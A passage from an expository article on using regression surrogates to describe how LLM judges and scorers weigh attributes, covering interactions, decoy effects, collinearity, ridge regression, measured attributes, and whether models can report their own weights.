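Here p is the emotional force of the statement and q is the remorse it expresses, both rated from 1 to 5, and z standardises each variable. M is the fit between the juror's and the defendant's backgrounds, calculated by multiplying the juror's ideology by a score for whether conservatives or liberals would sympathise with the defendant. Even this "additive" equation therefore contains an interaction. Background fit helped the defendant with most models and significantly hurt with none. Emotion helped with a modest majority of models, and remorse had a neutral effect on half.

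The second regression added the products pq, pM, qM and pqM. The table counts the signs of the coefficients across the 20 models.

| Term | Positive | Negative | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (p) | 3 | 17 | 8, all negative |
| Remorse (q) | 2 | 18 | 7, all negative |
| Background fit (M) | 18 | 2 | 4, all positive |
| Emotion × remorse | 17 | 3 | 8, all positive |
| Emotion × fit | 2 | 18 | 1, negative |
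| Remorse × fit | 4 | 16 | none |
| All three | 16 | 4 | none |

Wu concludes that emotion or remorse alone can backfire, perhaps because it looks like a performance or an admission of guilt, while the combination persuades. The evidence for an interaction between the two is fairly good, since the same eight models have both a significant negative coefficient for emotion and a significant positive one for the product of emotion and remorse. The further claim that background fit strengthens the combination has much less support, because the three-way term isn't significant for any model.

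In an equation with products, a negative coefficient for emotion is its effect when remorse and background fit are both zero, which never happens because the remorse scale starts at 1. For GPT-5.5, the coefficients are −2.79 for emotion and +4.69 for emotion × remorse. Suppose both ratings had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 and were independent. With a neutral background fit, one more point of emotion would then increase the severity by 1.7 points if remorse is 1, but reduce it by 0.4 if remorse is 3 and by 2.6 if remorse is 5. Emotion would increase the severity only in statements with little remorse, and its average effect would be small.

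The products are also strongly correlated with the variables they come from. If background fit averages zero and is independent of emotion, the same assumptions give a correlation of 0.95 between M and pM. The regression can then barely separate their effects, which may be why the coefficients for GPT-4o Mini are +8.3 for fit and −7.9 for emotion × fit. Centring the ratings before multiplying them would largely solve both problems.

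### Rival candidates

So far, each score has depended only on the candidate and the job. When a model compares several candidates, the effect of an attribute can also depend on the other candidates. If the model ranked candidates by separate additive scores, adding a third candidate could never change the order of the first two.

When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank random groups of three profiles, skills became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation mattered less. Names, education and past employers also gained weight, and the researchers warn that biases that look negligible in scoring may grow in ranking.

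The ranking prompt printed in the paper repeats the scoring prompt. It has a place for only one profile and asks for a score from 0 to 10, so readers can't tell what instructions produced the rankings. The comparison also uses normalised weights, which always add up to 100%, so an attribute's share can rise even if its own effect hasn't changed. For example, if three attributes have weights of 2, 1 and 0.1 and the first falls to 0.5, the third's share doubles from about 3% to 6%. This could partly explain the larger shares for names.

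The change in the order of skills and experience is harder to dismiss. A ranking limits how much a large difference can count, because a profile far behind a rival loses no more places to it than one just behind. This shrinks large effects relative to small ones, but it would be unlikely to put skills, whose largest penalty is 0.69, far ahead of experience, whose largest penalty is 2.25. If the model was given three profiles at once, it probably judged them differently than it would have one at a time.

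The order of the candidates can also affect which one a model chooses. In *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The paper reports a difference of 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both models chose the stronger résumé less than half of the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last. Researchers therefore have to show each group of candidates in every order, or at least randomise the order, before attributing a choice to the candidates' attributes.

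#### Decoys

An early experiment on rivals in hiring is Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded, to choose between two candidates with opposite strengths, and then added a third who was worse than one of them in every respect. For a nursing job, the candidates had these years of experience:

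| Candidate | Clinical decisions | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

The decoy is worse than the target on both attributes but beats the competitor on patient care, so nobody should hire it. Yet adding it made the models more likely to choose the target, which psychologists call the attraction effect. This happened in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in all but mechanical engineering with GPT-4, where it also appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all orders of presentation, so order doesn't explain the result. Neither a detailed warning about decoys nor different descriptions of the recruiter's role reliably reduced the bias. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit it by submitting a second, inferior CV.

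An additive model can still show a decoy effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a rule which adds up each option's ranks on the attributes can produce the attraction effect. The rule is additive in the ranks, but the ranks depend on which options are in the group. For the nurses, suppose that first place on an attribute earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. Without the decoy, the target and the competitor tie at 5 points. With the decoy, the target still gets 2 + 3 = 5, but the competitor gets 3 + 1 = 4 because the decoy pushes it from second to third place on patient care. The decoy itself gets 1 + 2 = 3.

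The same rule can't produce the compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option between two extremes. The middle candidate ranks second on both attributes and gets 2 + 2 = 4 points, while each extreme candidate gets 3 + 1 = 4, so all three tie. Valkanova and Yordanov saw strong signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4 and weaker ones in GPT-3.5. Adding up ranks therefore can't fully explain GPT-4's choices.

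#### Longer lists of options

A newer and larger test covers text classification instead of hiring. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a model that reads a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each. If every label had a fixed strength, adding a third label would leave the odds between the first two unchanged. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

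Jev's log-odds between two labels changed when another label was added, whatever kind of label it was. On texts where both the correct label and its strongest rival had a realistic chance, one extra label typically shifted the log-odds between them by 0.20 to 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for random variation. A shift of 0.20 raises a 50% chance to 55%, and a shift of 0.52 raises it to 63%. With 255 options, the typical shift was about 1, which raises a 50% chance to 73%.

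A label similar to the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer. This is the opposite of the attraction effect, in which the inferior nurse helped the candidate she resembled. The two studies may not conflict, because a similar label is a substitute for the answer rather than a visibly worse version of it. Still, because of this difference, the decoy experiments alone aren't enough to predict how a new applicant will affect the others.

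When Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label, added options barely changed the ratio between the answers, but the model chose the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Independence can also be undesirable in itself. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. With fixed strengths, it would have dropped to about 0.49 simply because the wrong answer was listed twice.

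### The setting of a choice

The weights can change even if the options stay the same. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Each question followed a cue that presented the purchase as either a pleasure (such as a treat after a small reward) or a practical matter (such as a routine replacement). On average, the pleasure cues more than doubled the share of premium choices.

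A cue could work like an additive bonus for the premium product, or it could change how much price and quality count. To separate these possibilities, Sun and colleagues fitted a regression to the models' preference for the premium product, measured in log-odds. In simplified form it is

preference = β₁H + β₂ log r + β₃H log r

Here H is 1 for a pleasure cue and 0 for a practical one, and r is the premium product's relative price or, in a second regression, its relative quality. β₁ is the bonus, and β₃ measures how the cue changes the weight of price or quality. The tested theory of human choice predicts that pleasure cues make buyers care less about price and more about quality.

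Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both predicted changes. Another 12% showed the reverse of both, and the remaining 62% matched the prediction for one attribute but not the other. The same model could react differently to different cues. Qwen 3 32B became more sensitive to both price and quality when the cue was to focus on enjoyment, but less sensitive to both when the cue presented the purchase as an upgrade made out of curiosity.

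The bonus also varied, with cues having the largest effects when a model had no clear preference without them. The limits of the probability scale can't fully explain this, because even in log-odds the effects were smaller when the model already had a clear preference.

A sentence that gives no information about the options can change both the overall preference and the weights, and the changes differ between models. The cues tested were deliberately strong, and scoring job candidates is a different task from the one tested. Still, a researcher who wants to use fitted weights with a differently worded job description should vary the wording in the experiment and include its interactions with the attributes in the regression.

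## Attributes measured from real texts

In the Malt experiment, the researchers chose every attribute of every candidate. A company that wants to know how a scorer treats its actual applicants has only their résumés, so a person, a program or another language model has to extract the attributes from them. The regression stays the same, but its coefficients are harder to interpret because attributes of real texts tend to occur together, nobody can record all of them, and some are recorded incorrectly.

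### Correlated attributes

Suppose a researcher rates six answers for detail and length, and a scorer grades them under two slightly different prompts.

| Answer | Detail | Length | Score, first prompt | Score, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

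OLS fits both sets of scores exactly. Under the first prompt, detail has a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.2. Under the second, the weights are reversed, although four of the six scores are the same and the other two differ by only 0.6 points. The first equation predicts the second set of scores with an R² of 0.98.

Detail and length have a correlation of 0.98 here, and only answers B and D show how to divide the weight between them. This problem is called collinearity. The two weights still sum to 1 under both prompts, because the data show clearly what happens when detail and length rise together. When two attributes have correlation r, collinearity multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1 / (1 − r²), compared with uncorrelated attributes. This factor is 27 in the example, so the standard errors are about five times as large. In a full factorial design, r is 0 and the factor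 is 1.

Collinearity does little harm to predictions as long as the attributes have the same correlation in new texts. But if people start padding their answers, the two equations give different predictions. For an answer rated 2 for detail and 9 for length, the first predicts a score of 3.4 and the second predicts 7.6.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression makes the weights more stable by penalising large coefficients. It minimises

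Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ bⱼ²

where the b's are the coefficients without the intercept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Giving a weight of 1 to a single attribute adds 1² = 1 to the second sum, but splitting it equally between two attributes adds only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Ridge therefore tends to share the weight among correlated attributes. For the six answers, it gives these weights:

| λ | First prompt: detail, length | Second prompt: detail, length |
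|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.39 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50, 0.42 | 0.43, 0.46 |

With λ at 10, the weights hardly depend on the prompt, and R² for the first set of scores is still 0.99. But ridge regression biases the weights. If the scorer really weighted detail four times as heavily as length under the first prompt, the fitted weights would still be nearly equal. Ridge also shrinks the weights overall, so their sum falls from 1 to 0.92.

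Researchers often choose the λ that predicts held-out data best. This is sensible for forecasting, but it can't show how the weight should be divided among the attributes, because very different divisions predict almost equally well. The penalty also depends on the attributes' units, so researchers usually standardise the attributes first.

### Missing and misread attributes

Suppose a scorer gives 8 points to correct answers and 5 to wrong ones, and ignores length. Half of the answers are long, and 80% of the long answers are correct, compared with 20% of the short ones. The fitted weights depend on which attributes the researcher records.

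| Recorded attributes | Weight of correctness | Weight of length |
|---|---|---|
| Both, without errors | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Length only | – | 1.80 |
| Correctness only, with 20% of readings wrong | 1.80 | – |
| Both, with 20% of correctness readings wrong | 1.32 | 1.32 |

If the researcher records only length, its estimated weight will include some of the effect of correctness. The bias is the effect of the omitted attribute times the difference in how common it is between long and short answers, or 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8. This can reverse the sign of a weight, so a scorer that deducted 1 point for length would appear to reward it with 0.8 points. In a factorial experiment, long and short answers would be correct equally often, so leaving out correctness would lower R² but not bias the weight of length.

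Errors in reading an attribute usually shrink its weight. Only 80% of the answers marked as correct are correct, as are 20% of those marked as wrong, so the two groups' mean scores differ by only 1.8 points. In the last row, length matches true correctness as often as the researcher's readings do, so the regression gives both the same weight, even though length has no effect on the scorer.

A larger sample doesn't remove these biases. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal them either, because the new cases have the same missing attributes and the same kinds of error.

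### JudgeProfile's 21 judges

Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each of the 21 judges chose the better response in every pair and compared the two on all 87 attributes. Each attribute had its own prompt, and the judges saw each pair in both orders, which required 182.7 million calls. A comparison counted as 1 or −1 if the judge named the same response in both orders, and as 0 otherwise.

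The researchers then fitted a logistic regression with a ridge penalty to each judge's overall choices. They left out the two smallest models because these models picked the second response in about 80% of the attribute comparisons, even after the responses were swapped.

| Measure, 19 judges | Result |
|---|---|
| Split-half reliability of a judge's weights | 0.911 to 0.986 |
| Mean correlation between two judges' weights | 0.609 |
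| Mean accuracy in predicting a judge's choices | 0.822 |

Split-half reliability is the agreement between weights fitted to separate halves of the data. It measures how reproducible the weights are, but high reliability doesn't rule out bias, because both halves have the same gaps and errors. Reliability depends on having enough data. Within single datasets of 617 to 4,481 pairs, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.78.

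In a simulation where all the judges had the same true weights, the mean correlation was 0.944, so noise can't explain the 0.609. But the size of a judge's weights also depends on whose attribute comparisons are used to fit them. Cao and colleagues refitted the weights using the majority's comparisons instead of each judge's own. The table shows mean weights relative to the average size of a judge's weights.

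| Attribute | Own comparisons | Majority comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Quality of the strategy | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Calibration | 1.92 | 3.26 |
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 |

Correctness and strategy swap ranks, and harmfulness loses more than half of its weight. Mean accuracy barely changes, from 0.822 to 0.820, so it gives almost no reason to prefer either set of weights.

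Cao and colleagues report no non-linear fits and leave interactions to future work. They also collected each overall choice only once, in one order, so they have no estimate of the noise ceiling. The equations get roughly 18% of choices wrong, which could be due to random variation, position bias, missing attributes or interactions. The study therefore measures how well an additive model predicts the choices, but doesn't test whether the judges combine attributes additively.

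#### Same attributes, different verdicts

Two judges can agree on the attributes and still disagree overall. When both had definite comparisons on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners in 14.5% of cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. In one pair of answers about home workouts, all 19 judges found the second more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found the first more insightful, but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better.

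Different weights are a natural explanation, but there are others. Agreement on 20 attributes leaves up to 67 unresolved, and the comparisons record only which response has more of an attribute, not how much more. Many attributes also overlap, such as verbosity, elaboration and level of detail, so 20 agreements may amount to far fewer than 20 independent ones. When the researchers required 40 agreements instead of 20, the share of cases with different winners fell from 14.5% to 7.5%, but the set of qualifying cases also changed. Leaving out the two smallest models lowers the original 14.5% to about 12%.

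The judges also disagreed most on some of the attributes with the largest weights. When they chose different winners, they agreed on the correctness of the final answer in only 66.0% of comparisons and on factual accuracy in 64.2%. Different readings of these attributes probably explain part of the disagreement. In another test, replacing a judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered prediction accuracy from 0.822 to 0.799, while replacing the judge's attribute comparisons lowered it to 0.739. Because the two replacements differ in size, these drops don't measure the relative importance of weights and readings, but they show that the readings matter.

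#### Fitting new weights to a chosen standard

The same attribute comparisons can also improve a judge's agreement with reference labels. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, which record human preferences, AI preferences or benchmark answers. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

RM-Bench contributed much of this gain, with an improvement of 29.37 points. Without it, the average gain was 3.99 points. In the pairs chosen from RM-Bench, the preferred response was plain and the rejected one was elaborately formatted, so the regression could find the right answer largely from style. The regression's weights may not transfer to other data. In the Nectar dataset, the more verbose response matched the label 79% of the time, but in PPE Best-of-K it matched only 27% of the time.

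Reweighting can also discard useful information. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, it lowered the accuracy of the strongest judge, Kimi-K3, from 93.5% to 80.5%, presumably because its own verdicts reflected knowledge that the weighted attributes did not capture.

### Court and credit decisions

Weller and Barkett's comparison of LLMs with a court and a bank also uses attributes of existing cases. The court data are 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded 45 yes-or-no features of each case, in categories such as delay and access to counsel. The credit data describe applicants by 20 attributes, such as loan duration and housing. Most of the credit analysis uses 600 cases, half labelled good risks and half bad.

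The table shows how well a surrogate predicted each model's credit decisions and how closely its weights resembled the bank's. AUC is the probability that the surrogate ranks a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC of surrogate | Cosine similarity to bank | Applicants rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.944 | −0.246 | 50.5% |
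| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.939 | −0.043 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.930 | −0.033 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.930 | +0.025 | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.907 | +0.057 | 9.2% |

The surrogates predict the models' decisions well, although their weights barely resemble the bank's. The bank's AUC was lower, at 0.776, perhaps because its officers knew things about applicants that aren't among the 20 attributes.

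Cosine similarity has two weaknesses as a measure of whether decision-makers think alike. It ignores the intercept, so a model that rejects almost everyone can have a similarity of 1 with one that approves most applicants. It is also sensitive to collinearity. In the example with six answers, the two sets of weights have a similarity of only 0.47, although their predictions are nearly the same.

Collinearity alone can't explain the credit results, because the models' decisions matched the bank's labels in only 44% to 54% of cases. Weller and Barkett treat these labels, good or bad, as the bank's decisions. But the labels may instead record who repaid, in which case the fitted weights describe default risk, not the bank's policy.

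When the prompt described the bank's weights, the models' weights moved closer to some of them. The checking account's average share of the total weight rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and loan duration's rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The share for sex and marital status barely changed, and the share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models. Weller and Barkett interpret this as possible resistance to using protected attributes. But because these are shares of a total, one attribute's share can fall just because other weights have grown.

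#### When the coder is also a judge

GPT-5.4-mini coded the features of the court cases and also had the highest similarity to the court (0.844). The paper doesn't discuss this overlap. If the model tends to code a delay as excessive in cases it would classify as violations, the coded feature partly contains its own verdict. The weights fitted to the court's decisions would then describe how the court responds to delay as coded by GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.4-mini's own decisions are likely to follow the same coding.

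The overlap probably isn't the main reason for the high similarity. Grok 4.1 Fast, from another company, reached 0.842 without coding the cases, and GPT-5.4-nano, from the same family as the coder, came last with −0.211. But GPT-5.4-mini's lead of 0.002 is far too small to show that it is the closest to the court. A direct test would be to refit all the weights after lawyers or a different model had coded the same cases, and see whether the ranking changes.

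In one analysis, Cao and colleagues used the majority's readings, which reduces the influence of any single coder. But their data have a milder overlap, because they screened the response pairs with Qwen3.5-27B, which later tied for the highest agreement with the other judges on attributes when their verdicts differed.

### Gaps between human and LLM scores

Measured attributes can also help to explain why LLM judges and people give different scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a model called Bridge, which assumes that a hidden score h determines how people grade a response. The LLM's hidden score is

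l = βh + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

where the x's are attributes of the response. A positive γ means that the LLM values an attribute more than people do, and a negative γ means that it values it less. Cut-offs convert the hidden scores into grades. The researchers calculate l from the probabilities that the LLM assigns to the possible grades, then estimate β and the γ's by fitting the model to human grades of the same responses.

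They applied the model to six LLM judges and two datasets, BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. They started with 47 attributes. GPT-4o-mini rated some, such as clarity and creativity, and simple programs measured the others, such as word count and the number of headers. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the six judges, so in its results the same model rated some of the attributes and made the judgements, the same kind of overlap as in the court study.

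To reduce collinearity, Maia Polo and colleagues merged strongly correlated attributes into a single variable. "Text length", for example, combines the numbers of words, characters, sentences and distinct words. The weight of such a group is more stable than its members' separate weights, but it doesn't show which member matters. The published procedure merges only attributes that rise together, so it keeps reading ease separate from the school grade needed to read a text, though the two measure nearly opposite things. For Llama-3.1-8B on BigGen Bench, the γ's of these two attributes were 0.45 and 0.27. Because the attributes are nearly opposite, their positive weights partly cancel out, and neither was significant after a correction for multiple tests, which is a typical sign of collinearity.

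On both datasets, all six judges valued length less than people did. On Chatbot Arena, they also valued creativity and engagement less and bold text more. Maia Polo and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causal effects. If people reward a useful quality that LLMs overlook, and longer responses have more of it, the gap will appear to be due to length unless the model includes that quality.

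The researchers also tested whether the method could detect a bias they had created. When they subtracted the number of headers directly from GPT-4o-mini's hidden score, the γ for headers fell by exactly 1. This had to happen, because the equation can absorb such a subtraction without any change in its predictions. In a more informative test, they told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to responses with headers. The γ for headers fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the γ for lists fell much more, from −0.17 to −3.06. The model may have penalised lists as well, or responses with headers may contain lists so often that the regression can't separate their effects. Adding a header to responses without lists, and a list to responses without headers, would show which explanation is right.

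### What assigned and measured attributes can show

If a researcher assigns attributes independently, a coefficient is an average causal effect, whether or not the equation includes every attribute that matters. If the researcher instead measures attributes in existing texts, the coefficient describes how scores differ between texts that differ in one attribute and have the same recorded values on the others. This difference is causal only if the measurements are accurate and no unrecorded feature that affects the score varies with that attribute.

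Measured attributes are better for describing the texts a scorer receives. They occur in realistic combinations, and a researcher can examine far more of them than an experiment could vary. Malt's experiment could only find effects of the attributes its researchers varied. A study of real profiles might show that spelling mistakes or long project descriptions also predict the score, and an experiment could then test whether they affect it.

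Additivity is much easier to test with assigned attributes. In the six answers, the product of detail and length has a correlation of 0.997 with the square of detail, so a regression could hardly separate an interaction between the two attributes from a curved effect of detail. In a factorial design, detailed answers are short as often as they are long, so the two explanations lead to clearly different predictions.

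A researcher can combine the advantages of both by editing real texts. For example, they can change one attribute in a real résumé, score both versions, and repeat this for many résumés. If only that attribute changes within each pair, unrecorded attributes can't bias the comparison. But an edit can change more than intended, so someone has to check the new version.

Some attributes can't change separately. Adding detail to an answer makes it longer, unless the writer cuts something else. An applicant deciding whether to add detail therefore needs to know the combined effect of more detail and more length. In the six answers, this effect is the sum of the two weights, which was 1 under both prompts even though the two weights swapped values.

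## Whether the fitted weights are the ones the model uses

Even a coefficient from a factorial experiment doesn't show how the scorer produces the effect. Gemini may have started near 8.4 points and subtracted 2.25 for short experience. Or it may have matched each profile to similar people in its training data, without any separate quantity for experience inside the network. If both procedures gave the same scores, the regression would have the same coefficients and R².

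### Hoffman's comparison with minerals

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. When aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph. Hoffman compared a regression equation to the chemical formula. The equation correctly describes some properties of the judge and helps predict further results, but it doesn't determine the judge's underlying structure.

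He illustrated this with two formulas for a judgement based on X and Y:

J = X + Y

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the two formulas give the same result whenever X + Y is not negative. The procedures still differ, since one adds two numbers and the other squares, multiplies and takes a root. If X and Y are always positive, no set of judgements can show which procedure the judge follows. A negative sum would distinguish them, since X = −2 and Y = −1 give −3 with the first formula and 3 with the second. More data therefore help only if they include cases where the two procedures give different results.

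Hoffman also described a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and explained the method at length. For example, two of the scores were supposed to count only if both were very high or very low. An equation written to match this explanation, with products and curved effects, had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings, while a weighted sum reached 0.91. The psychologist had also overstated the importance of both product terms. The psychologist may still have used a non-additive rule, because the researchers may have translated the explanation badly, and a weighted sum can fit such a rule well.

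A feature can get a nonzero coefficient even if the judge never saw it. Suppose a scorer receives only the first page of each two-page résumé and gives one point for every 100 words. A researcher records the résumé's total length and the length of its second page, both in hundreds of words. The first page's length is the difference between the two, so OLS fits the scores exactly, with a weight of +1 for total length and −1 for the second page. The second page therefore appears to lower the score, although the scorer never saw it.

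Hoffman warned about such variables, which statisticians call suppressors. As a remedy, he proposed a relative weight, the standardised coefficient times the attribute's correlation with the judgements, divided by R². If the lengths of the two pages are unrelated, the second page has no correlation with the score, so its relative weight is 0. A factorial experiment avoids the problem because attributes that the scorer doesn't see are unrelated to those it does.

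### Is prediction enough?

Hoffman considered a judgement process adequately described when a model predicts the judgements well and is reasonably simple, general and testable, even if the model doesn't resemble anything inside the judge. Dawes needed such a resemblance even less, because his aim was to predict outcomes.

The psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz tried to observe the judgement process directly. He had clinicians think aloud while they made diagnoses, and turned the recordings into computer programs with branching rules. These programs differ in form from a regression, but Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz (1979), in *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment*, argued that the two kinds of model can describe the same process at different levels of detail. On this view, a regression weight summarises how a judge trades one cue against another over many cases, while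 a branching rule describes the steps in a single case.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues against relying on surrogates. Rudin argues that an explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some inputs, because if it were always right, the original model would be unnecessary. The explanation may also use different attributes from the original model. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read directly. In hiring, for example, an LLM could extract attributes from a résumé, and a published formula could combine them.

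Hoffman's standard is enough for forecasting Gemini's scores for similar freelancers under the same prompt, but not for changing the scorer or using it on very different candidates. The regression can't show whether Gemini subtracts fixed penalties or relies on similar people in its training data. In the first case, a freelancer in an unfamiliar profession should lose the usual 2.25 points for inexperience. In the second, the penalty could be quite different.

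### Recovering planted weights

Researchers can check fitted weights by studying a model whose weights they chose themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 agents, each facing a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the agent always picked the option with the higher weighted sum.

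The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each agent. The training examples contained the choices but not the planted weights. Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate weights from those choices. The correlation between the fitted and the planted weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

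There are two main possible reasons why these correlations are below 1. The models may have learned the planted weights imperfectly, in which case an accurate regression should give weights that differ from the planted ones. Or the regression may have misestimated what the models learned, because fifty choices are not many for estimating five weights and the analysis also pulled the estimates towards zero, much as ridge regression does.

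One also can't infer the overall size of an agent's weights from its choices, because doubling all five weights leaves every choice the same. This alone would lower the correlation only to about 0.98. To measure the total estimation error, one could compute 50 choices directly from each planted rule and fit the same regression to them.

A correlation of 0.84 is also easier to reach because the planted weights could be positive or negative. Estimates with the right signs but all of the same size would have a correlation of 0.87 with weights drawn uniformly from −100 to 100. The published correlations therefore don't show how well the regression recovered the relative sizes. In hiring, the signs are often obvious, and people want to know the relative sizes. Correlating the absolute values of the estimated and planted weights within each agent would be a stricter test.

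The planted rule was additive, as the regression assumes. If the agents had multiplied two attributes or rejected every condo below a certain size, the regression would still have produced five weights. The experiment supports using regression to estimate weights when the scorer behaves additively, but it can't show that a given scorer behaves that way. It also doesn't show that the fine-tuned networks compute a weighted sum internally, since Plunkett and colleagues trained them only to make the same choices as the rule.

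### Asking the model for its weights

Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They asked in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, and averaged ten answers for each agent. They then trained the models to report the planted weights of half the agents and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlations between stated and fitted weights.

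| Preferences | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Not planted, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Not planted, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not been trained on the agents' choices, reported weights that were almost unrelated to the fitted weights of the fine-tuned models (0.10 and −0.01). Common sense about condos therefore can't explain the self-reports on planted preferences. For preferences that nobody planted, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose, general knowledge of what people like could explain much of the accuracy, because a model can use it both to choose and to describe the choice.

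The improvement after training is harder to attribute to common sense alone, although some of it may come from learning how to use the scale. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examine their own decision process. Fine-tuning on an agent's choices may have taught the models to describe that agent in a way that matches those choices. As with the planted weights, correct signs alone could produce correlations of this size.

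People also report their own weights imperfectly. The highest correlation between stated and fitted weights that Plunkett and colleagues cite for humans is about 0.80. Hoffman found that a person whose judgements are easy to model may still describe them badly. Two people rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. After correction for inconsistency, a weighted sum explained virtually all the variance in the first person's ratings but left about 18% unexplained in the second's. Yet the first person's stated weights differed noticeably from the fitted ones for three of the nine items, while the second person's were close.

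Freedman and Toni set models the easier task of naming the single most important attribute. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two software products. Each option was better on at least one of four attributes, so every choice involved a trade-off, such as between a drug's effectiveness and its safety. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one version with little or no reasoning and one with more.

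In Freedman and Toni's study, equations fitted to the models' choices predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the models named the equation's main attribute in only 61.0% of cases. The choice of surrogate explains little of this gap, since the three surrogates they compared agreed on the main attribute in 93% to 96% of cases. The models' answers weren't random either, since they named an irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases when the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label border.

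Agreement varied widely between models and topics. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning named the equation's main attribute in 36.8% of software choices, while GPT-5-mini with more reasoning did so in 85.2% of policy choices. More reasoning raised agreement by 5 to 20 percentage points for both GPT-5 models and Qwen, depending on the topic. Agreement was 7 to 21 points lower for the reasoning version of Ministral, but that version is a separately trained model, and the equations also predicted its choices less well.

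Asking the models to rate every attribute didn't improve accuracy overall. In separate conversations, they rated how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1, and the highest-rated attribute matched the equation's main attribute in 61.3% of cases, almost the same as before. The ratings were more consistent than the direct answers when the researchers repeated or rearranged a problem, so a model can report its reasons more consistently without reporting them more accurately.

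Near-ties account for many of the mismatches, as they did with the direct answers. When two attributes contribute almost equally, a small error in the equation can change which one ranks first, and neither clearly mattered most. With the ratings, disagreement was 55.3% in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest and 18.8% in the quarter where they were furthest apart, so the models sometimes gave a different reason even when one attribute clearly dominated the equation.

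### Removing an attribute

When the main attribute differs between a model and its surrogate, one can remove each of the two attributes in turn and see which removal changes the choice more often. Freedman and Toni did this in 314 such cases, using GPT-5-mini for drugs, Qwen for policies and Ministral for software. In one version of the test they deleted the attribute from both options, and in the other they set it to "medium" for both.

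| Change to the profiles | Choices changed, surrogate's main attribute | Choices changed, attribute named by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The surrogate better predicted what would change the decision. Removing the surrogate's main attribute often left the choice unchanged, but this is consistent with the equation. If two attributes contribute 2 and 1.5 in favour of an option and a third contributes 1 against it, removing the first still leaves a net 0.5 in favour.

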